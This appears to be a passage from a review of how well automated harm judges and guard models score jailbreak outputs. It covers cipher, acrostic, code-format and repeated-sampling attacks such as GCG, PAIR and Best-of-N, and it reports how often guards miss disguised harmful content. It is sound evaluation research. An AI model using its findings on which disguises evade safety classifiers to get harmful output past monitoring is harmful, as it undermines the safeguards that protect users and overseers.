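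A probe could also do fairly well just by detecting length, because the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and the encodings preserve this difference. Under an ordinary significance test, the probe's results were significant for 17 of the 19 encodings on Llama Guard 3 and 12 on WildGuard. Comparing requests of similar length reduced these counts to six and seven. After further checks, including one that tested the probe on requests it had not seen in training, only three encodings remained for each guard, and none was a cipher.

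In one of the discarded results, Llama Guard 3 appeared to recognise 77 of the 100 harmful requests written in a simple cipher and block none. But the general-purpose model from which Meta built Llama Guard 3 could not decode that cipher at all, so the probe was almost certainly detecting something other than the requests' meaning.

For this reason, Zhang, Feng and colleagues call the cipher results "unmeasured" and do not count them as failures to read. The probe can find only content that the guard stores in a simple form at the points where the researchers looked, so a different method might find more.

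The probe did work on text with invisible characters. Llama Guard 3 let 17 of 100 such requests through, and in about eight of those the probe found the harmful content in the guard's internal state. WildGuard let 29 through, and the probe found harmful content in about seven. These estimates are rough. Across repeated random splits of the data, they mostly fell between 2 and 16 for Llama Guard 3 and between 2 and 14 for WildGuard. The study did not test whether the guards' verdicts depend on the content the probe detected.

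All of these tests gave the guards requests without answers, but a harm judge usually reads the plain request alongside the encoded answer. The plain request might lead the judge to flag the gibberish that follows, or the judge might treat the gibberish as a failed answer and label it safe. The near-zero blocking rates on ciphers therefore don't predict how often either guard would miss a harmful answer in cipher.

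### Seven judges on Chinese answers

*Who Judges the Judges?*, published in September 2026, tests judges on answers. Its benchmark, C-SafeQA, starts from 269 points in an internal safety policy. The developers wrote each point as a question and as a statement, which gave 538 requests, and then disguised these in 21 ways. Nine of the disguises suit only statements and the other 12 suit both forms, giving 8,877 disguised requests. Four models (Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5) answered every plain and disguised request, producing 37,660 request-and-answer pairs.

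Other models supplied most of the reference labels, which are safe, unsafe or disputed. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each labelled every answer. What happened next depended on how far they agreed:

| First three models | Provisional label | Share that experts inspected |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | Their shared label | 20% |
| Two against one | A fourth model, Opus 4.8, decides | 40% |
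| All differ | Opus 4.8 decides | 80% |

Three safety experts independently labelled the inspected answers and then discussed disagreements. Their label replaced the models' label. The final set has 30,116 safe answers, 7,079 unsafe ones and 465 disputed ones.

This procedure focuses human review on the answers on which models disagree. It is less likely to catch errors that the models share, since experts never saw 80% of the unanimous cases. If all three models overlooked a hidden phrase, the answer would probably be labelled safe, and a judge that also overlooked it would be marked correct. The paper doesn't report how many answers fell into each group or how often the experts overruled the models. The annotators did have an important advantage over the judges, because they assessed each answer against the policy point behind the request, while the judges had only the request and the answer.

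The seven judges are all guard models or similar classifiers, and none was used to make the labels. The table shows their results on answers to the disguised requests. Qwen3Guard appears twice because its "controversial" verdicts can count as either safe or unsafe.

| Judge | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, controversial = unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 50.3% |
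| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, controversial = safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 62.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 57.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 53.1% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 65.0% |

Even the best judge missed more than a third of the unsafe answers. A judge can have high accuracy despite such misses, as in the earlier invented example. WildGuard agreed with 82% of the labels even though it missed 77% of the unsafe answers. The false positive rates come only from safe answers to risky requests, because the benchmark has no ordinary harmless requests.

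Some disguises also caused many false alarms. The median judge flagged 42% of the safe answers when the request arrived in fragments for the model to reassemble, and 32% when it arrived with noise characters for the model to strip out.

### Acrostics

The benchmark's results for particular transformations are more informative than the overall scores. Six of the 21 involve hidden, encoded or reformatted text:

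| Transformation | What the target model has to do | Safe | Unsafe | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrostic extraction | Report what the first characters of a supplied text spell | 96 | 976 | 4 |
| Acrostic generation | Write lines whose first characters spell a given phrase | 324 | 746 | 6 |
| Encoded output | Give the answer in a reversible code | 1,750 | 187 | 215 |
| Encoding and decoding | Decode the request, then carry it out | 607 | 319 | 150 |
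| Code-format output | Put the content into structured or code-like fields | 815 | 259 | 2 |
| Style-format output | Write an encyclopedia entry, a report or a literary text | 967 | 105 | 4 |

The seven judges' recall, the share of unsafe answers they caught, ranged from 0.67% to 13.81% on acrostic generation and from 1.33% to 26.43% on acrostic extraction.

The two acrostic tasks supply 1,722 of the 7,040 unsafe answers to disguised requests, so they lower every judge's overall recall. Recalculated from the published figures without the acrostics, YuFeng-XGuard's recall rises from 64% to between 77% and 84%. WildGuard's would be at most about 30%, so acrostics explain only a small part of its poor result.

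*Who Judges the Judges?* suggests that an acrostic scatters the characters that normally alert a judge, although the experiment did not test this explanation separately. The explanation fits acrostic generation well but is less convincing for extraction, where the user's text contains the acrostic and the model may simply state the hidden phrase. A judge might miss the harm there because a phrase of a few characters means little on its own, or because the exchange looks like a word puzzle. PolyGuard flagged 69% of safe answers overall but at most 26% of the unsafe extraction answers, so the appearance of the task seems to have influenced its verdicts more than the content did.

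Different definitions of harm may also explain some of the misses. C-SafeQA counts an answer as unsafe if it faithfully encodes, translates or reformats harmful content, even content the user supplied, unless the answer clearly serves a purpose such as criticism or moderation. Only about 56% of all the unsafe answers gave help of medium or high practical value. The paper has no separate figure for acrostics, but a short phrase can hold few instructions. A judge that looks for actionable content could read such an acrostic correctly and still call it safe. The low recall is therefore strong evidence that these judges don't enforce C-SafeQA's policy on acrostics, but weaker evidence that they can't read them.

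### Encoded answers and their uncertain labels

The paper plots each judge's recall on the other four transformations in the table but does not state the numbers. Researchers with approved access can calculate them from the published dataset, SparkShieldLab's *C-SafeQA*, which includes every judge's output. Some would be imprecise, such as recall on the style-format answers, which is based on 105 unsafe cases and has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. Those cases also mix literary texts with reports and encyclopedia entries.

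The reference labels for encoded text are themselves in doubt. The two encoding conditions produced 365 of the 465 disputed labels, although they make up only 9% of the answers to disguised requests. In these two conditions, 10% of answers were disputed, compared with 0.3% in the other 19 conditions combined. Disputed answers also outnumbered unsafe ones among the encoded output.

These labels make it hard to know how many of the encoded answers were unsafe. The unsafe rate would be 8.7% if all the disputed answers were safe and 18.7% if all of them were unsafe.

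The developers leave disputed answers out of the judges' scores, so the scores on encoded text cover only answers that the labellers could settle, which were probably easier for the judges too. SparkShieldLab also advises users to exclude judge outputs without a recognisable verdict. NeMo Guard produced 627 of these, WildGuard 120 and MD-Judge nine.

C-SafeQA labels an answer "disputed" if it is ambiguous or if the labellers could not reach a stable verdict. Few cipher texts are truly ambiguous, so many of the 365 disputes might be resolved by decoding the answers correctly or establishing that they are gibberish.

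### Decoding before judging

One remedy for a judge that can't read a code is to decode the answer first. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested how much difference this can make in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* They asked GPT-4o to decrypt harmless texts, harmful requests and harmful answers. In one version, Llama Guard screened the encrypted text before GPT-4o received it. In another, it screened the decrypted text that GPT-4o produced. The table gives the share of texts returned exactly right for one simple cipher. A large drop from the first column suggests that the guard blocked the output.

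| Text | No guard | Guard reads encrypted text | Guard reads decrypted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Harmful requests | 76% | 73% | 7% |
| Harmful answers | 95% | 93% | 23% |

Llama Guard blocked little of the encrypted text, but it blocked most of the harmful material once it was in plain language, and it did not block the harmless texts. The harmful "answers" were mostly short opening lines, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a guard would judge a full set of decoded instructions.

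Maskey and colleagues consider it overcautious to block these requests, because decrypting a dangerous question doesn't answer it. Harm judges could make a similar mistake when a target model decodes a harmful request, repeats it and stops there. A judge that scores the wording alone could count this as a successful attack.

Decoding also introduces mistakes. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on three ciphers that the researchers classed as easy, but only 0.07 on a fourth in that group. All five models failed on the harder ciphers. Newer models probably do better, but small decoding errors are harder to notice than complete failures. One output in the study contained "boom" where the original had "bomb", and an error like this could change a judge's verdict.

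Researchers can often avoid these mistakes, because they usually chose the encoding and can write a short program to reverse it exactly. A language model might instead refuse, summarise or tidy up the text, and if it repairs a garbled answer, the target model will look more capable than it was. A program can also collect the first characters of an acrostic. However, C-SafeQA's extraction results suggest that a judge may still miss the harm in an extracted phrase, so it probably needs the original request and a rubric that covers such phrases.

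A model that decodes text can lose details if it is told to summarise. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a decoder for guards that screen requests, including requests that appear as text inside images. A model transcribed each image, then restated the request plainly in one or two sentences. The transcripts contained 79.6% of the original request's content words, but the restatements contained only 39.6%. WildGuard blocked 92% of the harmful requests when it was given the raw transcripts and 69% when it was given the restatements. Encoded answers could lose details in the same way before they reach a judge, so the decoder should reproduce the text word for word.

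The researchers also tried having the guard screen both versions and block the request if it flagged either one. When attackers could choose among 11 disguises, the strongest guard with the decoder alone let them succeed on 68% of harmful behaviours with one target model and 70% with the other. Screening both versions reduced success to between 43% and 69%, depending on the guard and target model, but it also made the system refuse more harmless requests in all ten combinations of guard and target. Applying the same rule to answers would give a judge two chances to raise a false alarm on each one, which could inflate the attack success rate. Researchers could instead give the judge both versions together and ask for a single verdict, although the study did not test this.

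### When the answer is gibberish

Even a perfect decoder can't recover a message that the target model encoded incorrectly. If a model writing a bread recipe in cipher gets one letter wrong, "salt" may become "malt". If it stops following the cipher, the result is nonsense. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023), an early study of conversations in cipher, people checked whether 50 answers per cipher were valid text. The valid share ranged from 0% to 98%. The study also compared its GPT-4 judge with people, but only in one of its 11 subject areas, where the judge was 96.3% accurate.

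A target model may also misread an encoded request and write fluently about something else. As in the translation example described earlier, a judge that checks only for refusals will count gibberish and irrelevant answers as successful attacks.

Bin Safi measured how common irrelevant answers are. The study collected 12,000 answers to harmful requests, half to requests in ordinary spelling and half to respelled ones. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each answer one of four labels. For Arabic requests in Latin letters, averaged over ten models, it labeled 25.4% of answers as refusals, 5.0% as addressing the request, 64.2% as being about something else and 5.5% as having no usable content. A judge that checked only for refusals would report an attack success rate of about 75%, although only 5% of the answers addressed the request. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 1.0%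 of all 12,000 answers, and in at most 4.5% for any combination of model and respelling.

Answers were limited to 96 tokens, which might have cut some off before they became harmful. But when Bin Safi extended the limit to 256 tokens, the harmful share for respelled requests stayed at or below 4.0%. The four-way labels matched human ones fairly well, with a kappa of 0.76 to 0.88 for Arabic and English, but only 0.59 to 0.70 for Hindi.

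Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, used the label "confused" for harmless answers in which the model failed to understand or decode the request. Their other labels were "harmful", "partial" and "refusal". They sent 50 obfuscated requests to each of seven models and counted both "harmful" and "partial" answers as successes, which gave an attack success rate of 62.3%. Only 7.1% of the answers were labeled "harmful".

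Most of that success rate therefore depends on how the judge separates "partial" from "confused" answers. An answer that names the forbidden topic but garbles every step could fit either label. The judge, Phi-4, read only the first 500 characters of each answer and was also one of the seven models under test. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated its labels, and they decided to count partial answers as successes only after seeing its results. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm. The 62.3% figure is best treated as a provisional upper estimate.

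A separate "confused" label would still be useful in most tests with encodings. Confused answers shouldn't count as successful attacks, because they give the user nothing harmful. Counting them as refusals would also be misleading, since a model that fails to decode a request hasn't declined it. A later version that is better at ciphers might understand the same request and comply. Reporting the confused share separately shows how much of a model's apparent safety may come from its failure to decode requests.

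### Program code

Unlike cipher text, program code can be read without decoding. Its comments and variable names are often ordinary words, and a judge that has seen a lot of code can usually work out what a program is for. The few malware answers in *Style Over Substance* suggested that some judges may be harder to mislead about code than about prose.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) compared a model judge with people on 100 randomly chosen answers from tests of malicious code. The judge and the people agreed 87% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. This is slightly below the roughly 90% that JailbreakBench found for its best judges on ordinary answers, though a sample of 100 is too small to establish that such a small difference is real. The study doesn't report separate rates for missed harm and false alarms, so it is unclear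 which kind of mistake the judge made.

What a judge must check in code depends on the definition of harm. HarmBench's rules accept code with errors, so a judge only needs to recognise what a malicious program attempts. If the standard is real usefulness, it also matters whether the program runs, which a judge may not be able to tell from reading it. Two competent reviewers could disagree about a long program with one subtle bug.

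A code-like form can also hide harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests inside a code-completion task. Llama Guard 3 was an exception and blocked 94% of both, but the code form also raised its false alarms on harmless requests from 10% to 61%, so it may have been reacting to the form itself. Decoding did not help. After a model restated the code-wrapped requests in prose, the guards blocked only 18% to 27% of them. These were again requests, not answers, but they show that guards can miss harm in fully readable text.

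Most of C-SafeQA's code-format answers put a harmful statement into structured fields, such as those of a data record or configuration file, rather than giving a program that does something harmful. A judge that is good at recognising malware has no particular advantage on these answers, because the harm is in the statement and the code around it does nothing. About 24% of the code-format answers with a settled label were unsafe, compared with 10% for the style-format answers.

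## How often do judges disagree with people on answers produced under attack?

Most answers produced by jailbreaks are ordinary prose, which should be easier to judge than poems or acrostics. Yet published estimates of judges' accuracy range from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, report a judge that matched human labels on 98.6% of 624 answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, released in March 2026 and later accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, describes judges as "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip". These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the two teams had people label very different samples.

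### Labelling 6,642 flagged answers

Schwinn and colleagues sent 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests to four open models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack settings. One repeated the plain request many times. GCG appends optimised text to the request, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's verdicts to guide the optimisation. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful.

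A fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge then scored every answer, and people labelled only those above 0.5. The researchers reasoned that most attempts fail, so labelling every answer would have spent the budget on obvious refusals. They labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired outside labellers for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

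The labellers rated each answer from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A 3 meant the answer gave some relevant information with heavy caveats, and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. They rated the model's intent and compliance, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This is close to the "willingness" definition of harm.

Four judges scored the same answers: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The main test used 2,746 answers, selected so that half were harmful for every pairing of model and attack. Guessing would therefore score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

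A badly chosen cutoff does not explain these results. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the cutoff. A perfect judge gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

### What the filter does to the headline

The researchers labelled only flagged answers, which removed the cases that are easiest to judge. An attack might produce 800 plain refusals, 100 harmful answers and 100 harmless ones that look compliant, such as a confident reply to a different question. A judge that recognises every refusal and guesses on the rest will, on average, label 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. Without the refusals, the same judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%.

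The coin-flip comparison is therefore fair for answers that another judge has already flagged, but not for all answers produced under attack. The flagged answers still matter because the attack success rate (ASR) is calculated by counting them.

The filter also excludes any harmful answer that StrongREJECT missed, so no person would have seen a harmful allegory that it failed to flag. The study therefore can't show how often StrongREJECT misses harmful answers, and it can show the other four judges' misses only among answers that StrongREJECT flagged. For figurative and encoded outputs, missing harm is probably a more important error than flagging harmless answers.

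The choice of judges also limits the conclusion. All four date from 2024, and none is a leading commercial chat model. The researchers left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful material for judgment often led to account suspensions.

### Nearly four in five alarms were false

According to the dataset description in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, which is more worrying than the headline result. The preprint gives these as 78% and 22%, but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts fit the paper's remark that each level of harm had fewer answers than the one below. That would put at least two fifths of the answers in levels 1 and 2, so 78% could not be harmful. The preprint also gives the total once as 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642, the number in the ICML abstract.

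StrongREJECT's precision on these answers was therefore about 22%. The filter doesn't distort this figure, because precision is calculated only from flagged answers. The labellers weren't unusually strict, since they accepted instructions that would not work. If they had required answers to be useful in practice, precision would probably have been lower.

The most common human rating was 1, which the scale reserves for explicit refusals. This is odd because a StrongREJECT judge should rarely score a clear refusal above 0.5. One possible explanation is that labellers also gave a 1 to gibberish and to answers to a different question, since the scale has no level for either.

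Repeated sampling makes false alarms much more damaging. Best-of-N used up to 10,000 attempts per request. Suppose the target model never complies and the judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000. The chance of at least one recorded "success" is 63% after 1,000 independent attempts and almost 100% after 10,000.

To allow for false alarms, Schwinn and colleagues multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision:

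$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{corrected}}=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}}\times\text{precision}.$$

If the judge's precision is 25%, a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 60% becomes 15% after correction, because only a quarter of the answers it counted as successes were real ones. In the paper's highlighted example, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks and the lowest after correction.

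The correction has its own problem when success means at least one flagged answer per request. It treats each success as if it rested on a single flagged answer, but an attack may produce several. If each has a 22% chance of being harmful, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is harmful is

$$1-(1-0.22)^n,$$

or 71% for five flagged answers and 92% for ten. Multiplying by 22% would then correct far too much. Real false alarms on the same request probably share a cause, so the true probability is likely to be lower than the formula gives. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, which helps with this problem. The correction also ignores harm that the judge missed.

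Human ratings of harm did not rise consistently as the attacks progressed. The researchers take this as evidence that attacks stop a model from refusing without making its answers more harmful. But the filter weakens this evidence because it had already removed most of the early refusals.

### One set of answers, four success rates

Gao (June 2026) scored HarmBench's 596 human-labelled answers without filtering them in this way, using the HarmBench classifier and three small chat models. Each chat model received a short rubric and had to reply "Yes" or "No".

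The published figures imply that people labelled 270 of the answers (45.3%) harmful. The last two columns, calculated from the same figures, show the success rate each judge would have reported before and after the precision correction.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
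| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The classifier flagged too many answers as harmful, and correcting for precision brings its estimate close to the human figure. The chat models mostly missed harm, so the same correction moves their estimates further from the truth. Qwen2.5-3B caught only 16 of the 270 harmful answers, and its accuracy was barely above the 54.7% that a judge would get by calling every answer safe.

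These results are a reason for caution about small chat models with an untested rubric, but they don't show that chat models in general are poor judges. On JailbreakBench, Llama-3-70B with a rubric missed only 5.5% of the harmful answers. Gao acknowledges that the rubric's wording may explain part of the low recall. A judge that rarely answers "Yes" might also rank the answers well and only need a lower cutoff, but the study does not report results for other cutoffs.

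The classifier's accuracy was also about three points below the 93.2% that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Gao ran a compressed version, but it matched 98.7% of the benchmark's stored verdicts, so compression can explain at most 1.3 points of the gap.

Newer judges can differ just as much. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared Qwen3Guard with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The attack success rates based on the two judges' scores differed by about 30% on each of two target models.

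Two judges can agree on almost every answer and still give very different attack success rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored the same 12 million answers from a small Qwen model with two judges. The HarmBench classifier called 0.3% of them unsafe, while a judge called Granite called 4.4% unsafe, almost 15 times as many. Yet the judges must have agreed on at least 95% of the answers, since both called nearly all of them safe. The answers had no human labels to show which judge was closer. Although the HarmBench classifier flagged fewer answers than Granite here, it flagged too many in Gao's comparison with people.

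### Where agreement is high

Guan and colleagues needed a judge for a study of safety training. They collected 624 answers that three open models had given to two types of jailbreak, one based on role-play and one that discourages refusals. One of the authors read each request and answer in full, without seeing the automated labels, and marked 366 answers harmful and 258 safe. The team then compared three rubrics:

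| Rubric | Accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 90.5% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Second version | 96.0% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| Final version | 98.6% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

The final rubric, which the study used with DeepSeek-V3.2, counts an answer as harmful only if it gives usable help. It also has rules for particular kinds of answer, such as counting as safe an answer that repeats the request or a role-play transcript in which one character passes the request to another and nobody fulfils it.

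Those rules fit the role-play attack in the sample very closely. The paper doesn't report whether the team wrote them before or after seeing the judge's mistakes on these answers. If the team wrote them afterwards, part of the 98.6% comes from tuning the rubric to the same answers used to test it. The person who supplied the labels was also on the team that wrote the rubric, so the labels and the judge probably share a definition of harm. The result is good evidence that a capable model can apply its users' definition to two familiar attacks, but it gives little indication of how the judge would handle other attacks.

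Judges can agree closely with people even when many harmless answers contain no obvious refusal. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested its GPT-4 judge and a keyword judge, which looks for stock refusals, on the same 100 answers. The two missed the same number of harmful answers, but the keyword judge wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. The percentages imply that the keyword judge wrongly flagged 33 of the 62 harmless answers and GPT-4 only three, so GPT-4 must have recognised many harmless answers that had no obvious refusal. The sample is small, but the result counts against the idea that judges can only guess when there are no stock refusals.

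*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had people check 300 answers in several languages. They labeled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150 unsafe, and the paper concludes that the two are closely consistent. But these totals don't show whether people and GPT-4o flagged the same answers, and they could have agreed on anywhere from about 5% to 95% of the 300.

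Studies of defences have a related problem, because a good defence leaves few harmful answers to find. *DoubtProbe* tested a target model on 2,600 code-like requests, and a GPT-4o judge labelled 15.2% of the outputs harmful without a defence and 0.1% with the new defence. A judge that called everything safe would agree with GPT-4o on about 85% of the undefended outputs and 99.9% of the defended ones.

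### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Answers people labelled | Share harmful | Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 2,746, all flagged by StrongREJECT | 50% | Four judges from 2024 | 53% or 57% on average |
| Gao | 596 from HarmBench | 45% | HarmBench classifier | 90.1% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 100 from one benchmark | 38% | GPT-4 | 92.0% |
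| Guan and colleagues | 624 from two attacks | 59% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.6% |

Two of these studies tested the HarmBench classifier. It was right about 90% of the time on its own validation set, but only 45% to 58% on the two groups of flagged answers described earlier. The judge was the same each time, but the flagged answers came from newer target models and different attacks, their labellers followed different rules, and the StrongREJECT filter had removed the easy cases. The data don't show how much each difference contributed to the drop, but the filter alone could plausibly account for much of it.

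The precision figures are easier to reconcile, because precision depends on the share of answers that are harmful. The StrongREJECT rubric had a precision of 92% in the study by Guan and colleagues, while the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge that Schwinn and colleagues used as a filter had a precision of about 22%. But 59% of the answers in the Guan study were harmful, and the share is far lower in attacks that make thousands of attempts. If only 3% of answers were harmful, the StrongREJECT rubric would have a precision of 20% at the same error rates. Even the final rubric, which was 98.6% accurate, would have a precision of only 57%. A judge can therefore pass a careful validation and still wrongly flag many answers in a large attack.

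That calculation assumes that error rates are the same across attacks, which they probably aren't. Schwinn and colleagues found that accuracy varied by attack, target model and type of harm, and that answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. They suggest that some attacks distort the answers, which then no longer resemble the harmful text used to train the judges.

The definition of harm also affects accuracy. Guan and colleagues gained eight points by changing the rubric. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used their own definitions, while the labellers rated compliance. Some of the recorded errors may therefore reflect different definitions, but this alone is unlikely to reduce a good judge's accuracy to chance.

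It is unclear how much a stronger judge would help on the hard cases. The researchers have released their data, so a relatively cheap way to find out would be to run a current frontier model on the 6,642 labelled answers, with a rubric that matches the labellers' instructions. This would not answer the question for poems or ciphers, because none of the four validations reports separate results for figurative or encoded answers.

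### When judges agree with each other

Researchers without human labels often use agreement between judges as a substitute. Schwinn and colleagues tested this with a Judge Concordance score. If a share $p_x$ of the judges calls answer $x$ harmful, the score is

$$S_{JC}(x)=1+p_x\log_2 p_x+(1-p_x)\log_2(1-p_x).$$

The score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores only 0.19. The score is the same whichever way the majority votes and whatever the correct label is.

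The researchers averaged the agreement score over the answers to each of the 100 requests and compared each average with the judges' accuracy. Agreement did not reliably predict accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. This could happen if they all learned to treat the same feature, such as a confident opening, as a sign of harm.

The filter probably exaggerates the problem. StrongREJECT had already scored every harmless answer in the sample as harmful, so similar judges were more likely than usual to make the same mistake. If the sample had included ordinary refusals, unanimous verdicts would have been right much more often.

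Schwinn and colleagues also used the labels to build two datasets. One of them, *JudgeStressTest*, contains the 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges was right, about 35% of the balanced set. The share would have been about 24% if the judges had made independent mistakes and each had been right 55% of the time. When the other three judges were all wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, which also suggests shared mistakes.

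The other dataset, *ReliableBench*, keeps the 41 requests whose answers were easiest to judge, with an average accuracy of 70%. Part of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose the requests by their measured accuracy, with an average of only about 27 balanced answers per request. This selection also leaves out subtle cases. The benchmark may give more trustworthy comparisons between attacks, but it can't show how accurate judges are on difficult material.

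### Do panels of judges help?

A majority vote, like the one in the poetry study, works best when the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families differed on tasks other than harm scoring. In two of the three datasets, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

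For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time.

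On the main dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes made little difference. A panel can still be useful when researchers have no human labels, because they need those labels to identify the best judge. The average judge scored about 67.5% on the main dataset, so the panel did better there than a randomly picked judge would on average.

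Harm judges may be more or less correlated than this. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between different judges' verdicts on the same answers. These figures can't go into Kohli's formula because they measure how correlated the verdicts are, not the errors. Two excellent judges would have highly correlated verdicts because both would usually be right.

Panels often use a stricter rule than a simple majority. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges from different companies, including GPT-6 Astra Pro and Grok 4.6, and confirmed a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. An earlier panel of three had worked badly because one member confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it received, so the result depended on a single vote. The researchers kept every judge's verdict, so others can apply a different rule without repeating the judging.

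The four-out-of-five rule reduces false alarms but misses more harm. If five independent judges each catch 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, the panel will wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless answers but catch only 74% of harmful ones. If the judges' errors are correlated, both rates will be closer to those of a single judge. In this study, the panel saw only answers that a faster scorer had already marked as possible successes, so it could remove the scorer's false alarms but not recover harmful answers the scorer had missed.

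Such a majority rule could make figurative or encoded answers much harder to score correctly. If only the two strongest judges understand an allegory or can decode a cipher, the other three will outvote them.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives automated evaluators separate tasks. The system checks for a refusal, looks for encodings or other transformations, and decodes the text where necessary. It scores whether the answer legitimises the harm and whether it enables it, then applies a rule for that type of hazard. Unlike voting, this design deals directly with encoded answers, but a mistake in an early stage can affect the verdict.

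Its developers calibrated the evaluator on 859 human-labelled answers, which came from only 15 original requests, ten attacks and 12 target systems. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, and a single reviewer labelled each of the rest. The developers also used these labels to choose between candidate evaluators, so they would need newly labelled answers to estimate how often the chosen one is wrong.

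## When do judge errors raise or lower the reported attack success rate?

Marking a harmless answer as harmful raises the reported attack success rate (ASR), and missing a harmful answer lowers it. The net effect depends on the judge's error rates and on how many of the model's answers are harmful, so the same judge can overstate the ASR for one model and understate it for another.

### The error formula

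Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers is truly harmful. The judge flags the harmful answers that it doesn't miss, plus its false alarms on the harmless ones, so on average it reports

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}}=(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,p+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for tests with one answer per request. The hypothetical judge described earlier has a false negative rate (FNR) of 25% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. When 20% of the answers are harmful, the reported rate is 19%, which is nearly correct even though 18 of the judge's 200 verdicts are wrong. When only 5% are harmful, the reported rate is 8.5%.

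The two kinds of mistake cancel when $\mathrm{FPR}(1-p)=\mathrm{FNR}\,p$. Solving for $p$ gives the crossover rate,

$$p^*=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}}.$$

The judge inflates the ASR when the true rate is below the crossover $p^*$, because false alarms outnumber misses, and deflates it when the true rate is above. For the invented judge, $p^*$ is about 17%. Researchers don't know the true rate, but they can compare the reported rate with the crossover, because both rates are on the same side of it as long as the judge flags a larger share of harmful answers than of harmless ones.

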